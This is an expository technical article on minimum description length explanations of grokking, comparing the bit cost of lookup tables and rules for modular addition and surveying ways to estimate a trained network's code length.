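# Minimum description length accounts of how neural networks switch from memorizing to using a rule

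## Memorizing, finding a rule, and counting the cost in bits

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a criterion for choosing between explanations of the same data. The best explanation is the one that takes the fewest bits in total, counting both the bits needed to write down the explanation and the bits needed to write down the data with its help. Researchers have applied the principle to neural networks since the early 1990s. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training changes those weights until the function gives the right outputs on a set of examples. A network can produce these outputs by storing the answers one at a time or by computing a rule, and some networks store answers for a long while before they switch to a rule. The MDL account attributes this switch to description length. Each new example adds to the bits needed for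 stored answers but not to the bits needed for a rule, so with enough examples the rule takes fewer bits.

### Addition modulo 113

Addition modulo 113 adds two numbers and takes the remainder after division by 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The numbers from 0 to 112 form 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs, each with one correct sum. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) on 30% of these pairs, about 3,830, and kept the rest for testing. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol that didn't show its place in the order, such as that 5 comes after 4.

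A lookup table of the 3,830 sums and a procedure that adds both solve the training problem perfectly, so they give the same answers on the training pairs. On a pair missing from the table, the procedure still gives the right sum, but using the table is no better than guessing among 113 numbers.

Training loss is the average penalty for wrong or low-confidence predictions on the training examples, and test loss is the same average on examples held out of training. A network with low training loss has memorized if its test loss is high, and generalizes if its test loss is also low. In Nanda and colleagues' experiment, training accuracy quickly reached 100% while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy climbed to nearly 100% only after around 10,000 passes through the training data.

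Generalizing long after fitting the training data is called grokking, a name that comes from *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022). In the paper's most striking case, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 answered that half almost perfectly within 1,000 optimization steps, but needed close to a million to do the same on the other half.

The rule is well defined here because Nanda and colleagues worked out how their trained network computes its answers. The network places each number at an angle on a circle and adds two numbers, a and b, by composing rotations. It then scores each candidate answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is a multiple of 2π/113, so the score peaks when c is the correct sum. The network combines five such frequencies. Deleting any one of them from the output raised the loss significantly, while deleting everything else cut the loss by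 70%. This mechanism developed gradually between about epoch 1,400 and epoch 9,400 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), while test loss stayed flat. Test accuracy jumped afterwards, as the remaining memorization disappeared, so it is a late sign of the change inside the network.

### Loss as a number of bits

The network outputs a probability for each of the 113 possible answers. Suppose Alice knows the correct sums and wants to send them to Bob, and both already have the list of pairs and a copy of the trained network. She should give shorter codewords to the answers the network rates as more likely. If four answers have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, she can use the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. No codeword is the beginning of another, so Bob always knows where one ends. In this code, an answer with probability p takes exactly −log₂ p bits.

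The general reason is the Kraft inequality. A code of this kind with lengths L(z) exists only if the sum of 2^(−L(z)) over all messages z is at most 1, and any whole-number lengths that meet this condition are achievable. This limits how many codewords can be short. The lengths −log₂ p reach the limit exactly, since probabilities add up to 1. These lengths are rarely whole numbers, but Alice can encode the entire sequence of answers as one message, so rounding adds at most one bit in total, as Grünwald explains in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*.

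For labels y₁, …, yₙ with inputs x₁, …, xₙ, the code length is

L(labels given inputs) = −Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that this is exactly the cross-entropy loss, the standard training objective for classifiers. The same identity holds for language models, which assign a probability to each next word or word fragment. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains that the usual way of training such a model is therefore already a search for maximum compression. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) gives the equivalence in the same form.

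Machine-learning software normally uses natural logarithms, so it measures loss in nats. One nat is 1/ln 2, or about 1.443 bits, and multiplying the average loss by the number of examples gives the total. A network that spreads its probability evenly over the 113 answers has a loss of ln 113 ≈ 4.73 nats, or 6.82 bits per sum, so sending the answers to the 3,830 training sums takes about 26,100 bits. The finished network of Nanda and colleagues had a test loss of 0.00000024 nats. Using it, Alice could send the answers to all of the nearly 9,000 held-out sums in about three thousandths of a bit.

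### Paying for the model

That price leaves out the network. Bob would not normally have a copy, and he cannot train one himself, because training requires the labels that he is waiting for. Alice must send the model too, and the full cost is the length of a two-part code:

L(total) = L(model) + L(data given model).

Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, proposed minimizing such a total for time series, where the shortest description determines both the number of parameters in the model and their values. Grünwald and Roos (2019), in *Minimum Description Length Revisited*, credit that paper with the name MDL and with the two-part code. Curve fitting is a standard illustration. For any n points with different x-values, there is a polynomial of degree n − 1 or lower that passes through all of them. The data take no more bits once Bob has this polynomial, but writing it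 down can take n coefficients. A polynomial of low degree with small errors usually gives a shorter message and usually predicts new points better.

Alice's message has to convey only the labels, because Bob already knows the inputs. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) justifies this convention on the grounds that supervised learning aims to learn how labels depend on inputs, not how the inputs are distributed. For the addition table, the convention doesn't affect how solutions compare, since telling Bob which 3,830 pairs Alice has in mind would add the same number of bits to every solution.

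Alice can send the lookup table as her model in about 26,100 bits, after which the training sums need no further bits. Sending the sums without a model also takes 26,100 bits, so a pure lookup table compresses nothing, as DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues observe in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024). Each additional pair adds 6.82 bits to the table, while a rule takes about the same number of bits however many pairs it has to cover. There is therefore a crossover point, an amount of data at which the two totals are equal. The training loss is close to zero for both solutions because it omits L(model), the term in which they differ.

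L(model) is harder to calculate for a real network than for a table. The transformers of Power and colleagues had about 400,000 weights outside the layers that handle the symbols. At the usual 32 bits per weight, sending them takes 12.8 million bits, more than 400 times as many as sending the answers to half of the division table. The encoded network is also the same length before and after grokking, because the number of weights never changes. A useful code has to be short for weights that have some pattern. The alternative is a prequential code, which sends each label using a network trained on the labels already sent and so never transmits weights.

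### Kolmogorov complexity

The set of all computer programs comes closest to a code that favours no particular kind of pattern. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. Grünwald compares sequences of 10,000 binary digits. If the sequence is the block 0001 repeated 2,500 times, a one-line loop can print it. If it comes from fair coin tosses, the shortest program almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence. There are fewer short descriptions than sequences, so at most a fraction 2^(−k) of all sequences of a given length can have a description more than k bits shorter than themselves. The chance of saving more than 20 bits on coin tosses is therefore below one in a million under any code, provided that the code is fixed before the tosses.

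The same is true of labels without a pattern. A network can fit random labels perfectly, but when Blier and Ollivier trained one on randomly labeled images of handwritten digits, using an objective that included the bits needed to encode the weights, the code length settled at that of uniform guessing.

Kolmogorov complexity has two drawbacks as a measure. Nobody can compute it in general, because no program can find the shortest program for every input. Any program that produces the object gives only an upper bound. Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language, although the invariance theorem limits the difference between any two general-purpose languages to a constant that is the same for all data. This constant hardly matters for very long data, but it may matter a good deal for 26,100 bits' worth of sums. For example, addition modulo 113 is one short expression in a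 language with a remainder operation, but if the "programs" are the weights of a transformer, the same rule has to appear as matrices of sines and cosines.

In *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) proved that there are codes for transformers whose shortest total description length matches the Kolmogorov ideal, up to a constant, as the networks grow without limit. They add that this guarantee is not enough to ensure good performance for real models and datasets, which are finite. So anyone who claims that a rule is "simpler" than a table needs to state which code they are using to measure simplicity.

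### The shortest code as the most probable hypothesis

Code lengths also have a reading as beliefs. Bayes's rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after seeing data D as

P(H | D) = P(D | H) · P(H) / P(D).

Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive MDL from it by taking negative logarithms:

−log₂ P(H | D) = −log₂ P(D | H) − log₂ P(H) + log₂ P(D).

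The last term is the same for every hypothesis. If the prior probability of H is 2^(−L(H)), where L(H) is its code length, the other two terms on the right are the two parts of the two-part code. The hypothesis with the shortest total code is therefore also the most probable. A hypothesis whose total code is 10 bits shorter than another's is 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as probable.

Grünwald treats the preference for short codes as a strategy that is sensible when data are few, even if the process behind the data is very complicated, so the prior need not express a belief that the world is simple. The most probable hypothesis also does not always give the best prediction. In an example from Vitányi and Li, a coin lands heads with probability either 1/3 or 2/3, and the evidence favours 1/3 by two to one. The chance of heads is 1/3 under the more probable hypothesis, but the weighted average over both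 hypotheses is 4/9, which is the better forecast.

This kind of averaging matters for in-context learning, in which a trained model uses examples in its input to adapt its predictions without changing its weights. GPT-3, the model in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), typically received 10 to 100 worked examples of a task in its input. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) applies the term to any use of context that improves predictions, including both identifying a task seen in training and learning a new one.

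### Three claims that need separate evidence

The MDL account of the switch contains three claims, each of which could be true without the next: the rule has a shorter code than memorization, a network's measured code gets shorter when the network switches, and code length drives the switch.

Once the coding scheme and the amount of data are fixed, one can calculate whether the rule has the shorter code. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) work through a small case in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, where the task is to predict strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. A network that solves the task perfectly took 139 bits to describe. Evolutionary searches that started from this network, but penalized the size of the weights instead of their code length, ended at networks of 460 and 600 bits. Those networks fitted the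 training strings slightly better, saving about 34 and 17 bits on the data, far less than the extra 321 and 461 bits needed to describe them.

DeMoss and colleagues measured code length by compressing networks throughout training on arithmetic modulo 113. The compressed size rose while the networks memorized and fell as they generalized. In networks trained without regularization, meaning without any penalty or noise that discourages complicated weights, the compressed size stayed high and the networks never generalized. These sizes are upper bounds, so the measured drop depends partly on how good the compression is.

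DeMoss and colleagues suggest that the change in complexity is the central mechanism behind grokking. If they are correct, code length should fall when the network switches to the rule, but it would also fall then if something else caused the switch and shortened the code as a side effect. Nanda and colleagues attribute the final cleanup to weight decay, which penalizes large weights, not the number of bits. They saw no grokking without weight decay or some other regularization, though the division run of Power and colleagues generalized without weight decay, very late.

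Training also misses some short rules. The formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97 fits on one line, yet the networks of Power and colleagues only memorized its table, even when trained on 95% of the entries. Shaw and colleagues built by hand a transformer that has a short code and generalizes well, but standard optimizers starting from random weights failed to find anything like it. Abudy and colleagues started ordinary gradient training from perfect networks for three formal languages, and training moved away from them, with or without the usual penalties on weight size. Because training did not settle on the available short code in these cases, the third claim needs an account of what in the training procedure would push a network towards shorter codes.

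## When a lookup table costs more bits than a rule

The crossover point between a lookup table and a rule has a simple formula. Take n distinct inputs, each with one of V equally likely labels. A label takes log₂ V bits, so the table costs

L(table) = n log₂ V.

A perfect rule costs K bits to describe. Bob can then work out every label himself, so the labels need no further bits:

L(rule) = K.

The two costs are equal at the crossover point

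n* = K / log₂ V,

and the rule has the shorter total code for any larger n.

### The budget for addition modulo 113

At 6.82 bits per label, a table of all 12,769 sums takes about 87,100 bits. DeMoss and colleagues trained their addition networks on 20% of the pairs, and a table of those roughly 2,554 sums takes about 17,400 bits. If the rule takes 2,000 bits, it is smaller than the table once there are more than about 293 examples, and it takes less than an eighth as many bits as the table for the 20% training set. If the rule takes 200,000 bits, it is smaller only above about 29,300 examples, but only 12,769 exist, so the table is smaller even when it covers every pair.

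The number of bits needed to state a rule depends on the code. In Python, addition modulo 113 is `lambda a,b:(a+b)%113`, which takes 160 bits at 8 bits per character, less than a table of 24 sums. This assumes that the receiver knows which symbol stands for which number, but the networks of Nanda and colleagues started training without that information. The symbols can be matched to the numbers in 113! ways, so specifying the right match takes log₂ 113! ≈ 612 bits. The rule then takes 772 bits in total and is shorter than the table only when there are at least 114 examples.

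Alice could also send the rule as a neural network. With 25,000 weights at 8 bits each, this would take 200,000 bits. Yang and colleagues point out that encoding weights requires choosing a precision, and that this choice affects the trade-off between the two parts of the code. At 2 bits per weight, the same network would take 50,000 bits, provided it still adds correctly after such coarse rounding. That is fewer bits than the table of all 12,769 sums takes, but still many more than the table for the 20% training set.

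The crossover point therefore depends on the code as well as the data. Grünwald warns that this could make the two-part method arbitrary. Alice could encode the complete addition table as the single bit 0 and begin every other message with 1. The Kraft inequality allows only a few codewords this short, so the trick helps only if Alice knew in advance which table she would need. An early remedy, which Grünwald traces to Rissanen, was to choose the code for hypotheses that minimizes the total length in the worst case over all data. This requires dividing the continuous range of parameter values into a grid, which isn't always feasible.

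In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small transformers of many sizes on half of the division table for various prime moduli. For modulus 113, they put the information needed to memorize the labels at n log₂ V, or about 43,300 bits. They also measured capacity, the largest number of bits of random data that a network stores under a given training procedure, at about 0.785 bits per weight. Storing the labels would therefore take about 55,000 weights. The smallest networks that answered nearly all of the training and test questions correctly had slightly fewer weights than this, so by this rough comparison the rule took less space than the table.

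Larger networks had enough room for the table, but over a range of sizes they still generalized without memorizing first. Although capacity limits what a network can store, it doesn't determine which solution training finds. Within this family of networks, capacity also depends only on the number of weights, so it can't replace K in the formula for the crossover point.

### Why storing the answers saves nothing

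A complete lookup table compresses nothing, and neither does a partial one. Suppose Alice puts m of the n labels into her model and Bob has no information about the others. The total cost is

m log₂ V + (n − m) log₂ V = n log₂ V.

Each label that Alice stores takes 6.82 bits off the data part of the message and adds the same number to the model part. If a network memorized the 2,554 training sums one at a time, its average training loss would fall from 6.82 bits to zero while the total code length stayed at 17,400 bits. The total would actually be slightly higher, because Bob also needs instructions for looking up an entry.

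A table gets shorter only if it uses some structure in the data. Addition gives the same result in either order, so Alice can store one sum for both 5 + 9 and 9 + 5 and tell Bob to swap the numbers when necessary. This reduces the full table from 12,769 entries to 6,441, or about 43,900 bits plus the short instruction. For a random 20% of the pairs, the same instruction saves only about 10% of the entries, because most of these pairs don't also appear in the other order in the training set. Solutions can lie between a pure table and a complete rule. A partial rule also saves more as the data cover more of the table.

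### Rules with exceptions

Real training labels contain mistakes. Suppose that a fraction e of the labels are wrong, and that each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the V − 1 incorrect answers. Alice can send the rule, followed by a list of exceptions. She has to tell Bob which examples are exceptions and what their labels are. There are roughly 2^(n·h(e)) ways to choose which en of the n examples are wrong, where

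h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

is the binary entropy. Identifying the exceptions therefore takes about h(e) bits per example, and the total is

L(rule with exceptions) = K + n[h(e) + e log₂(V − 1)].

At e = 5% and V = 113, the list of exceptions takes 0.29 bits per example for the positions and 0.34 for the labels, or 0.63 in all. That is about 1,600 bits for the 20% training set, so a 2,000-bit rule and its exceptions take about 3,600 bits together. The lookup table still takes 17,400 bits, because a wrong label needs as many bits to store as a right one. With every pair included, the rule and its exceptions take about 10,000 bits and the lookup table about 87,100.

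The exceptions reduce the rule's advantage per example, which moves the crossover point to

n* = K / [log₂ V − h(e) − e log₂(V − 1)].

The table below uses this formula to show the total number of bits a 2,000-bit rule requires for 6,384 examples, half of all pairs. Storing the labels of these examples in a lookup table takes about 43,500 bits at every noise level.

| Wrong labels | Exceptions, bits per example | Crossover point, examples | Rule with exceptions, total bits |
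|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 293 | 2,000 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 323 | 6,000 |
| 35% | 3.32 | 571 | 23,200 |
| 80% | 6.17 | 3,066 | 41,400 |

The rule loses its advantage over a lookup table only when 112 out of every 113 labels are wrong, because each label is then equally likely to be any of the 113 numbers, whatever the true sum is.

Vitányi and Li work through a similar case with curves. All but one of n points lie exactly on a quadratic, and each number takes d bits to write down. Using the quadratic takes 3d bits for its three coefficients and 2d bits for the coordinates of the stray point. A polynomial through all n points takes nd bits, so the quadratic gives a shorter description when there are more than five points.

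Counting exceptions can favor an uninformative rule. If the data are the sentences in the *Oxford English Dictionary*, a grammar that accepts every possible string has no exceptions and takes almost no bits to describe, but it contains no information about English. This problem doesn't arise in the addition task, because Bob already has the inputs and Alice has to send a label for each one.

Instead of listing the exceptions, Alice can send a model that gives probability 1 − e to the rule's answer and divides the remaining e equally among the other answers. A correct label then takes −log₂(1 − e) bits and a wrong one takes log₂((V − 1)/e) bits. The average is again h(e) + e log₂(V − 1). Storing the exceptions in the model only moves bits from the data part to the model part, just as a lookup table does. If two networks both contain the rule, one that reproduces every wrong label can therefore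 have nearly the same total code length as one that reproduces none.

Networks trained on partly corrupted data can learn the rule and also memorize the corrupted labels, or they can learn only the rule. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on half of a modular addition table, with 35% of the training labels replaced by random ones. Without regularization, the networks reached almost 100% accuracy on both the test pairs and the training labels, including the corrupted ones. With enough weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), test accuracy stayed at 100%, but training accuracy settled near 65% because the networks gave the true sums for the corrupted examples.

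In the networks that both memorized the corrupted labels and learned the rule, the two abilities depended largely on different neurons. Neurons whose weights followed a regular wave supported the rule. When Doshi and colleagues deleted the least wave-like neurons first, accuracy on the corrupted labels fell and test accuracy stayed high. Deleting the most wave-like neurons first had the opposite effect. Total code length gives little reason to prefer either keeping or dropping the memorized exceptions, and in these experiments regularization determined which the network did.

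The case with 80% wrong labels is harder for the MDL account. When the network trains on half of the pairs, a 2,000-bit rule saves only about 2,200 of the table's 43,500 bits, and a rule of more than about 4,200 bits saves nothing. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on this much data and noise. The memorized labels made the unmodified networks much less accurate on test pairs. But when Liu and Lu split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and kept only the strongest frequency, what remained reached near-perfect test accuracy. The discarded frequencies mostly reproduced the wrong labels.

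The rule formed even where a zero-bit rule would have shortened the total code by less than 10%. This is compatible with the MDL account if the network's rule takes fewer than 4,200 bits in the relevant code, but accuracy measurements can't show whether it does. The bit budget also doesn't predict which labels the networks fit first. Liu and Lu found that the networks fitted the wrong labels slightly earlier than the correct ones at the start of training.

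### Distinct items and repeated samples

The calculations above assume that every example is a new input. In many training sets, the same items come up repeatedly, and the comparison can then go the other way. Suppose that N samples come from D recurring items. Alice writes each item into the table once, at a cost of c bits, and the general rule costs K bits. If the table predicts each sample with s fewer bits than the rule does, the totals are equal at

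N* = (cD − K) / s.

Beyond this number of samples, the table has the shorter total code, even though it takes more bits to write down. New items make the table longer, but more samples of old items only increase the number of bits it saves. The table saves bits only if the rule leaves something unpredicted. A perfect rule for sums predicts every answer, so s = 0 and repetition never makes the table's total code shorter than the rule's.

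In some tasks, even the rule leaves something unpredicted. Suppose the answers have the form ux + v modulo 113, where the hidden numbers u and v stay the same within a sample but change between samples. Each sample is a series of different x's, and Bob has to predict each answer from the earlier ones. A rule that solves for u and v needs two answers before it can predict the rest, and encoding those two takes 2 × 6.82 = 13.64 bits per sample. If only D of the 12,769 possible pairs (u, v) ever occur, a table of those pairs reduces this to log₂ D bits, but each pair takes 13.64 bits to store. Both solutions need the arithmetic, so the bits that describe it roughly cancel.

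With D = 100, the table takes 1,364 bits and saves 7.0 bits per sample, so it shortens the total description after 195 samples. With D = 5,000, it takes 68,200 bits and saves only 1.35 bits per sample, so it needs about 50,400 samples. Fifty times as many pairs require about 260 times as many samples because a longer table takes more bits and also narrows down the possibilities less. If all 12,769 pairs occur, the table saves nothing.

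The table fails on any pair it doesn't contain, whereas the rule works for all of them. After enough samples, the table has the shorter code even though it generalizes worse to new pairs. This is because MDL compares descriptions of the data Alice has to send, and a table can describe recurring data very well.

Transformers can also shift from a general rule to memorization. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) trained networks on a fixed set of linear relations, each to be inferred from a few noisy examples in the input. When the set was of intermediate size, the networks first behaved like ridge regression, a general method that also works for relations outside the set. Later they specialized in the relations they had seen, and their loss on new ones rose. Carroll and colleagues explain the change by a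 trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* fits a similar trade-off to trained networks, with savings that grow more slowly than N.

The same competition occurs in image classification. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) defines a solution's total description length as a fixed number of bits for the model plus N times the average number of bits per label, where N is the number of training examples. The totals for two solutions can therefore cross as N grows. In one of the paper's tasks, a network had to tell whether a handwritten digit was smaller or greater than 5. Each image also had a small watermark from a bank of random patterns. The watermarks predicted the label better than the digit's shape did, but the network had to memorize the bank to use them. As the number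 of training images grew, the networks came to rely on the shape and then switched to the watermarks. On this account, the switch to watermarks should require more training images when the bank is larger, because the lookup table takes more bits to describe while the rule based on shape stays the same length.

N counts the samples that Alice has to send, not the number of times a network sees them. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, every training step draws new samples, so N grows throughout training. The addition network of Nanda and colleagues saw the same training sums on every pass. Bob needs each sum only once, so the repeated passes didn't change the code length of either the table or the rule. If the rule had the shorter code when the network finally used it, it already had the shorter code while the network was memorizing, so a crossover in code length as data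 grows can't explain the delay.

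## How the code length of a trained network is estimated

The number of labels determines the code length of a lookup table, but finding the code length of a network's rule requires measuring the network. The file that holds the weights is far too long to use as this measure. DeMoss and colleagues used a one-layer transformer for addition. A standard layer of that size has about 197,000 weights, not counting those that handle the symbols, which take up 6.3 million bits at 32 bits each.

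Compressing the file of a network's weights hardly helps to estimate its code length, because most of the file is noise. A network starts with random weights and training adds more randomness, so many digits of a typical weight don't affect the network's answers. When DeMoss and colleagues compressed the unaltered weights with bzip2 throughout training, the file size stayed almost constant, dipping only slightly around the time the networks generalized. No procedure can remove such noise in general, because it is undecidable whether a given string is random. Researchers therefore estimate code length by using the network's predictions to determine which details of the weights matter.

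### Rounding and compressing the weights

DeMoss and colleagues discard detail from the weights for as long as the loss stays close to its original value, and only then compress the file. This removal of detail is coarse-graining. One round of it has four steps:

1. Reduce the rank of each weight matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each made from one column and one row, and the smallest pieces often contribute very little. A matrix of 128 by 512 has 65,536 entries, but its ten largest pieces take only 6,400 numbers. With more than 102 pieces there is no saving, and the matrix stays as it is.
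2. Round every remaining number to the nearest multiple of a bin width, which is the same for the whole network.
3. Compute the loss of the altered network, and reject the network if the loss has changed by more than a set tolerance.
4. Compress the altered weights with bzip2 and record the file size.

A search program repeats these steps with other ranks and bin widths and keeps the smallest file. The resulting files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from naive compression. Without rank reduction, rounding produced files about twice as large and did not show the rise and fall in complexity for networks that learned addition and subtraction with weight decay.

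The file size is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the coarse-grained network, because the file and its decompression program together form a program that prints the network's weights. The original network, with all its random digits, would still take millions of bits. Under MDL, Alice can send whichever network makes her total message shortest, but any loss in accuracy lengthens the part of the message that encodes the labels. The main results of DeMoss and colleagues use a tolerance of 1. If that means 1 nat per example, the labels of the 2,554 training sums can take up to 3,700 more bits than under the original network, about a fifth of the length of the lookup table. In principle, the best tolerance under MDL is the one that minimizes the total message length.

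The bound may be far from tight. An addition network's weights can follow sine waves that a short formula would generate, but bzip2 detects repeated byte sequences rather than formulas. Dividing 6.3 million bits by 30 to 40 gives roughly 160,000 to 210,000 bits, still about ten times the size of the lookup table. Compressed size can therefore show that a network has become simpler during training, but it's too loose a bound to use as K in the formula for the crossover point.

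Another way to shorten the file is to train fewer numbers. Alice and Bob can use a shared seed to generate the same random low-dimensional slice of weight space, and Alice then trains and sends only her coordinates within it. Blier and Ollivier calculated from earlier published results that 290 coordinates, or 9,280 bits, were enough for 90% accuracy on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images. That figure excludes the bits needed to encode the labels. If the network's outputs didn't indicate which 10% of its answers were wrong, correcting them would take about 47,000 more bits. The method also requires a special training run, so it can't measure a network that is already trained.

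### Noisy weights and the bits-back argument

Rounding with one bin width gives every weight the same precision, although some weights matter much more than others. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp (1993) showed how to vary the precision from weight to weight and count the bits this saves.

Hinton and van Camp start from a simpler code, in which Alice sends every weight at the same fine precision and Bob expects the weights to follow a bell curve around zero. The number of bits for a weight grows with its square, so minimizing the total code length amounts to ordinary training with weight decay. This code takes no account of how precisely each weight has to be set, which they call "a terrible waste of bits."

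Suppose instead that Alice and Bob agree on 256 equally likely values for a weight, and that after training the network works equally well with any of 16 neighbouring values. Naming one value out of 256 takes 8 bits. Alice can use 4 bits of an unrelated message to choose which of the 16 to send. Once Bob has received the weights and then the labels, he can repeat Alice's training, find out which 16 values were acceptable, and recover the 4 bits from the one she chose. Sending the weight therefore takes a net 8 − 4 = 4 bits. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces this bits-back argument to work by Wallace in 1990.

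The calculation is the same for continuous distributions. Let P be the prior, the distribution of a weight that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, and let Q be the posterior, the distribution that Alice has after training. Sending a value w to within a small tolerance t takes −log₂ t − log₂ P(w) bits, and Bob recovers −log₂ t − log₂ Q(w) of them. The tolerance cancels, and the average cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

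KL(Q ‖ P) = average over Q of log₂ [Q(w) / P(w)].

For a bell-curve prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 1 costs 6.6 bits if its noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, 3.3 bits at 0.1, and 1.2 bits at 0.5. A weight whose posterior is the same as its prior costs nothing. But noise in the weights makes the predictions worse, so the labels take more bits. The total, or variational code length, is

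L(variational) = KL(Q ‖ P) + average over Q of [−Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) classifies this as a two-part code, with the divergence as the part that describes the model. The sum of the two parts changes smoothly with the means and noise levels, unlike the size of a compressed file, so gradient training can minimize it directly.

Hinton and van Camp tried this on 105 molecules, each described by 128 numbers, using a network with 521 weights. On 420 other molecules, ordinary training gave an error 0.967 times that of always guessing the average. Noisy weights reduced this to 0.286, slightly better than the 0.317 from carefully tuned weight decay. But the network with the shortest code had the same negative value for every weight but one, and it predicted no better than guessing the average. Hinton and van Camp call this "a serious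 embarrassment" for either MDL or their way of describing weights. Training went straight to such a network unless they first counted the code length of the weights at 5% of its true value and then raised that percentage gradually.

The code also treats the noise in each weight as independent. If only the sum of two weights matters, one can rise and the other fall by the same amount without changing the predictions. Independent noise can't represent this trade-off, so the divergence overstates the information in the weights. Ordinary training also gives each weight a single value, so anyone computing the network's variational code length has to choose a posterior afterwards.

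### Sending the labels instead of the weights

With a prequential code, Alice doesn't send weights at all. She and Bob agree on an architecture, the random starting weights and an exact training procedure, including when to stop. They then proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends a first block of labels as if all V labels were equally likely, at log₂ V bits each.
2. Alice and Bob each train a network on the labels sent so far. They use the same random numbers, so their networks are identical.
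3. Alice sends the next block of labels using the probabilities that this network gives.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has every label.

If the first block has t₁ labels, the total is

L(prequential) = t₁ log₂ V + Σₛ −log₂ p(block s + 1 | network trained on blocks 1 to s).

Once Bob has all the labels, he can train on them to get Alice's final network without receiving any more bits. The message therefore conveys both the model and the data, although every bit encodes a label.

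Retraining after every label would be very slow. For CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, Blier and Ollivier retrained at only 13 points, starting with 10 images and doubling the number up to 40,960. Marty and colleagues also use growing blocks and start each network from new random weights, whereas Yang and colleagues continue from the weights of the previous block.

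Blier and Ollivier compared the resulting code lengths on both sets of images. The code lengths for sending the weights, either at full precision or after practical network compression, are lower limits because they leave out the labels.

| Code | MNIST, bits | CIFAR-10, bits |
|---|---|---|
| Even guessing, no model | 199,000 | 166,000 |
| Weights at 32 bits each | over 8.6 million | over 428 million |
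| Compressed weights | over 400,000 | over 14 million |
| Variational | 22,000 to 24,000 | 89,000 |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 45,300 |

The variational code was much longer than the prequential one, even though training directly minimized its length. It was also shortest for small networks, whose test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was below 70%, compared with 93% for the best prequential network. Blier and Ollivier suggest that the optimization may have been imperfect, that independent bell curves may fit the true posterior badly, or that even the exact Bayesian code may be long. They doubt that the choice of prior was the cause, since several priors gave similar results.

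In classical statistics, two-part, Bayesian and prequential codes give nearly the same code length once there is enough data, with the model accounting for about ½ log₂ n bits per weight, where n is the number of examples. Neural networks don't meet the conditions for this result, so a code length measured by one method can't be substituted for one measured by another. For the addition network, with 197,000 weights and 2,554 examples, the formula would give 1.1 million bits for the model.

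### Separating the model from the data

The model's share of a prequential code is the total code length minus the bits that the labels would have taken if the receiver had had the final network from the start. Marty and colleagues picture this difference as the area under the learning curve and above the final loss. By this measure, a solution that a network can learn from few examples has a short code.

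The result depends on which loss one subtracts. Yang and colleagues define regret with the final network's loss on the training labels. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use its loss on test examples, because they want to know how much generalizable information a language model gains from further training. Surplus description length, an earlier measure by Whitney and colleagues, uses the best loss on new examples that any network of the given type can achieve. For n training examples and losses in bits per example,

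regret = L(prequential) − n × final training loss

excess description length = L(prequential) − n × final test loss

surplus description length = L(prequential) − n × best achievable loss.

Suppose the 2,554 training pairs have random labels from 0 to 112. No network can predict the next block's labels better than chance, so the prequential length is about 17,400 bits, the same as for a lookup table. If the final network has memorized all the labels, its training loss is zero and its regret is 17,400 bits. On new pairs, it can do no better than 6.82 bits per label, or about 17,400 bits for 2,554 labels, so the excess description length is 17,400 − 17,400 = 0.

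Now suppose the labels are correct sums, and that the intermediate networks assign equal probability to every possible sum until they have trained on about 600 examples, then predict every sum correctly. The prequential length is 600 × 6.82, or about 4,100 bits. The final network's training and test losses are both zero, so the regret and the excess description length are also about 4,100 bits.

The table below adds a case in which 5% of the labels are wrong in both training and test data. It assumes that each network gives well-judged probabilities on pairs it hasn't seen.

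| Training labels | Final network | Prequential length, bits | Regret, bits | Excess description length, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Has memorized every label | 17,400 | 17,400 | 0 |
| Random | Guesses evenly | 17,400 | 0 | 0 |
| Correct sums | Uses the rule | 4,100 | 4,100 | 4,100 |
| 5% wrong | Uses the rule and has memorized the wrong labels | 5,300 | 5,300 | 3,700 |
| 5% wrong | Uses the rule only | 5,300 | 3,700 | 3,700 |

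Regret includes both stored answers and structure that helps on new examples, while excess description length includes only the structure. The two differ by the number of training examples, n, times the gap between test loss and training loss. In the fourth row, this difference is 1,600 bits, which equals the length of the list of exceptions to the rule.

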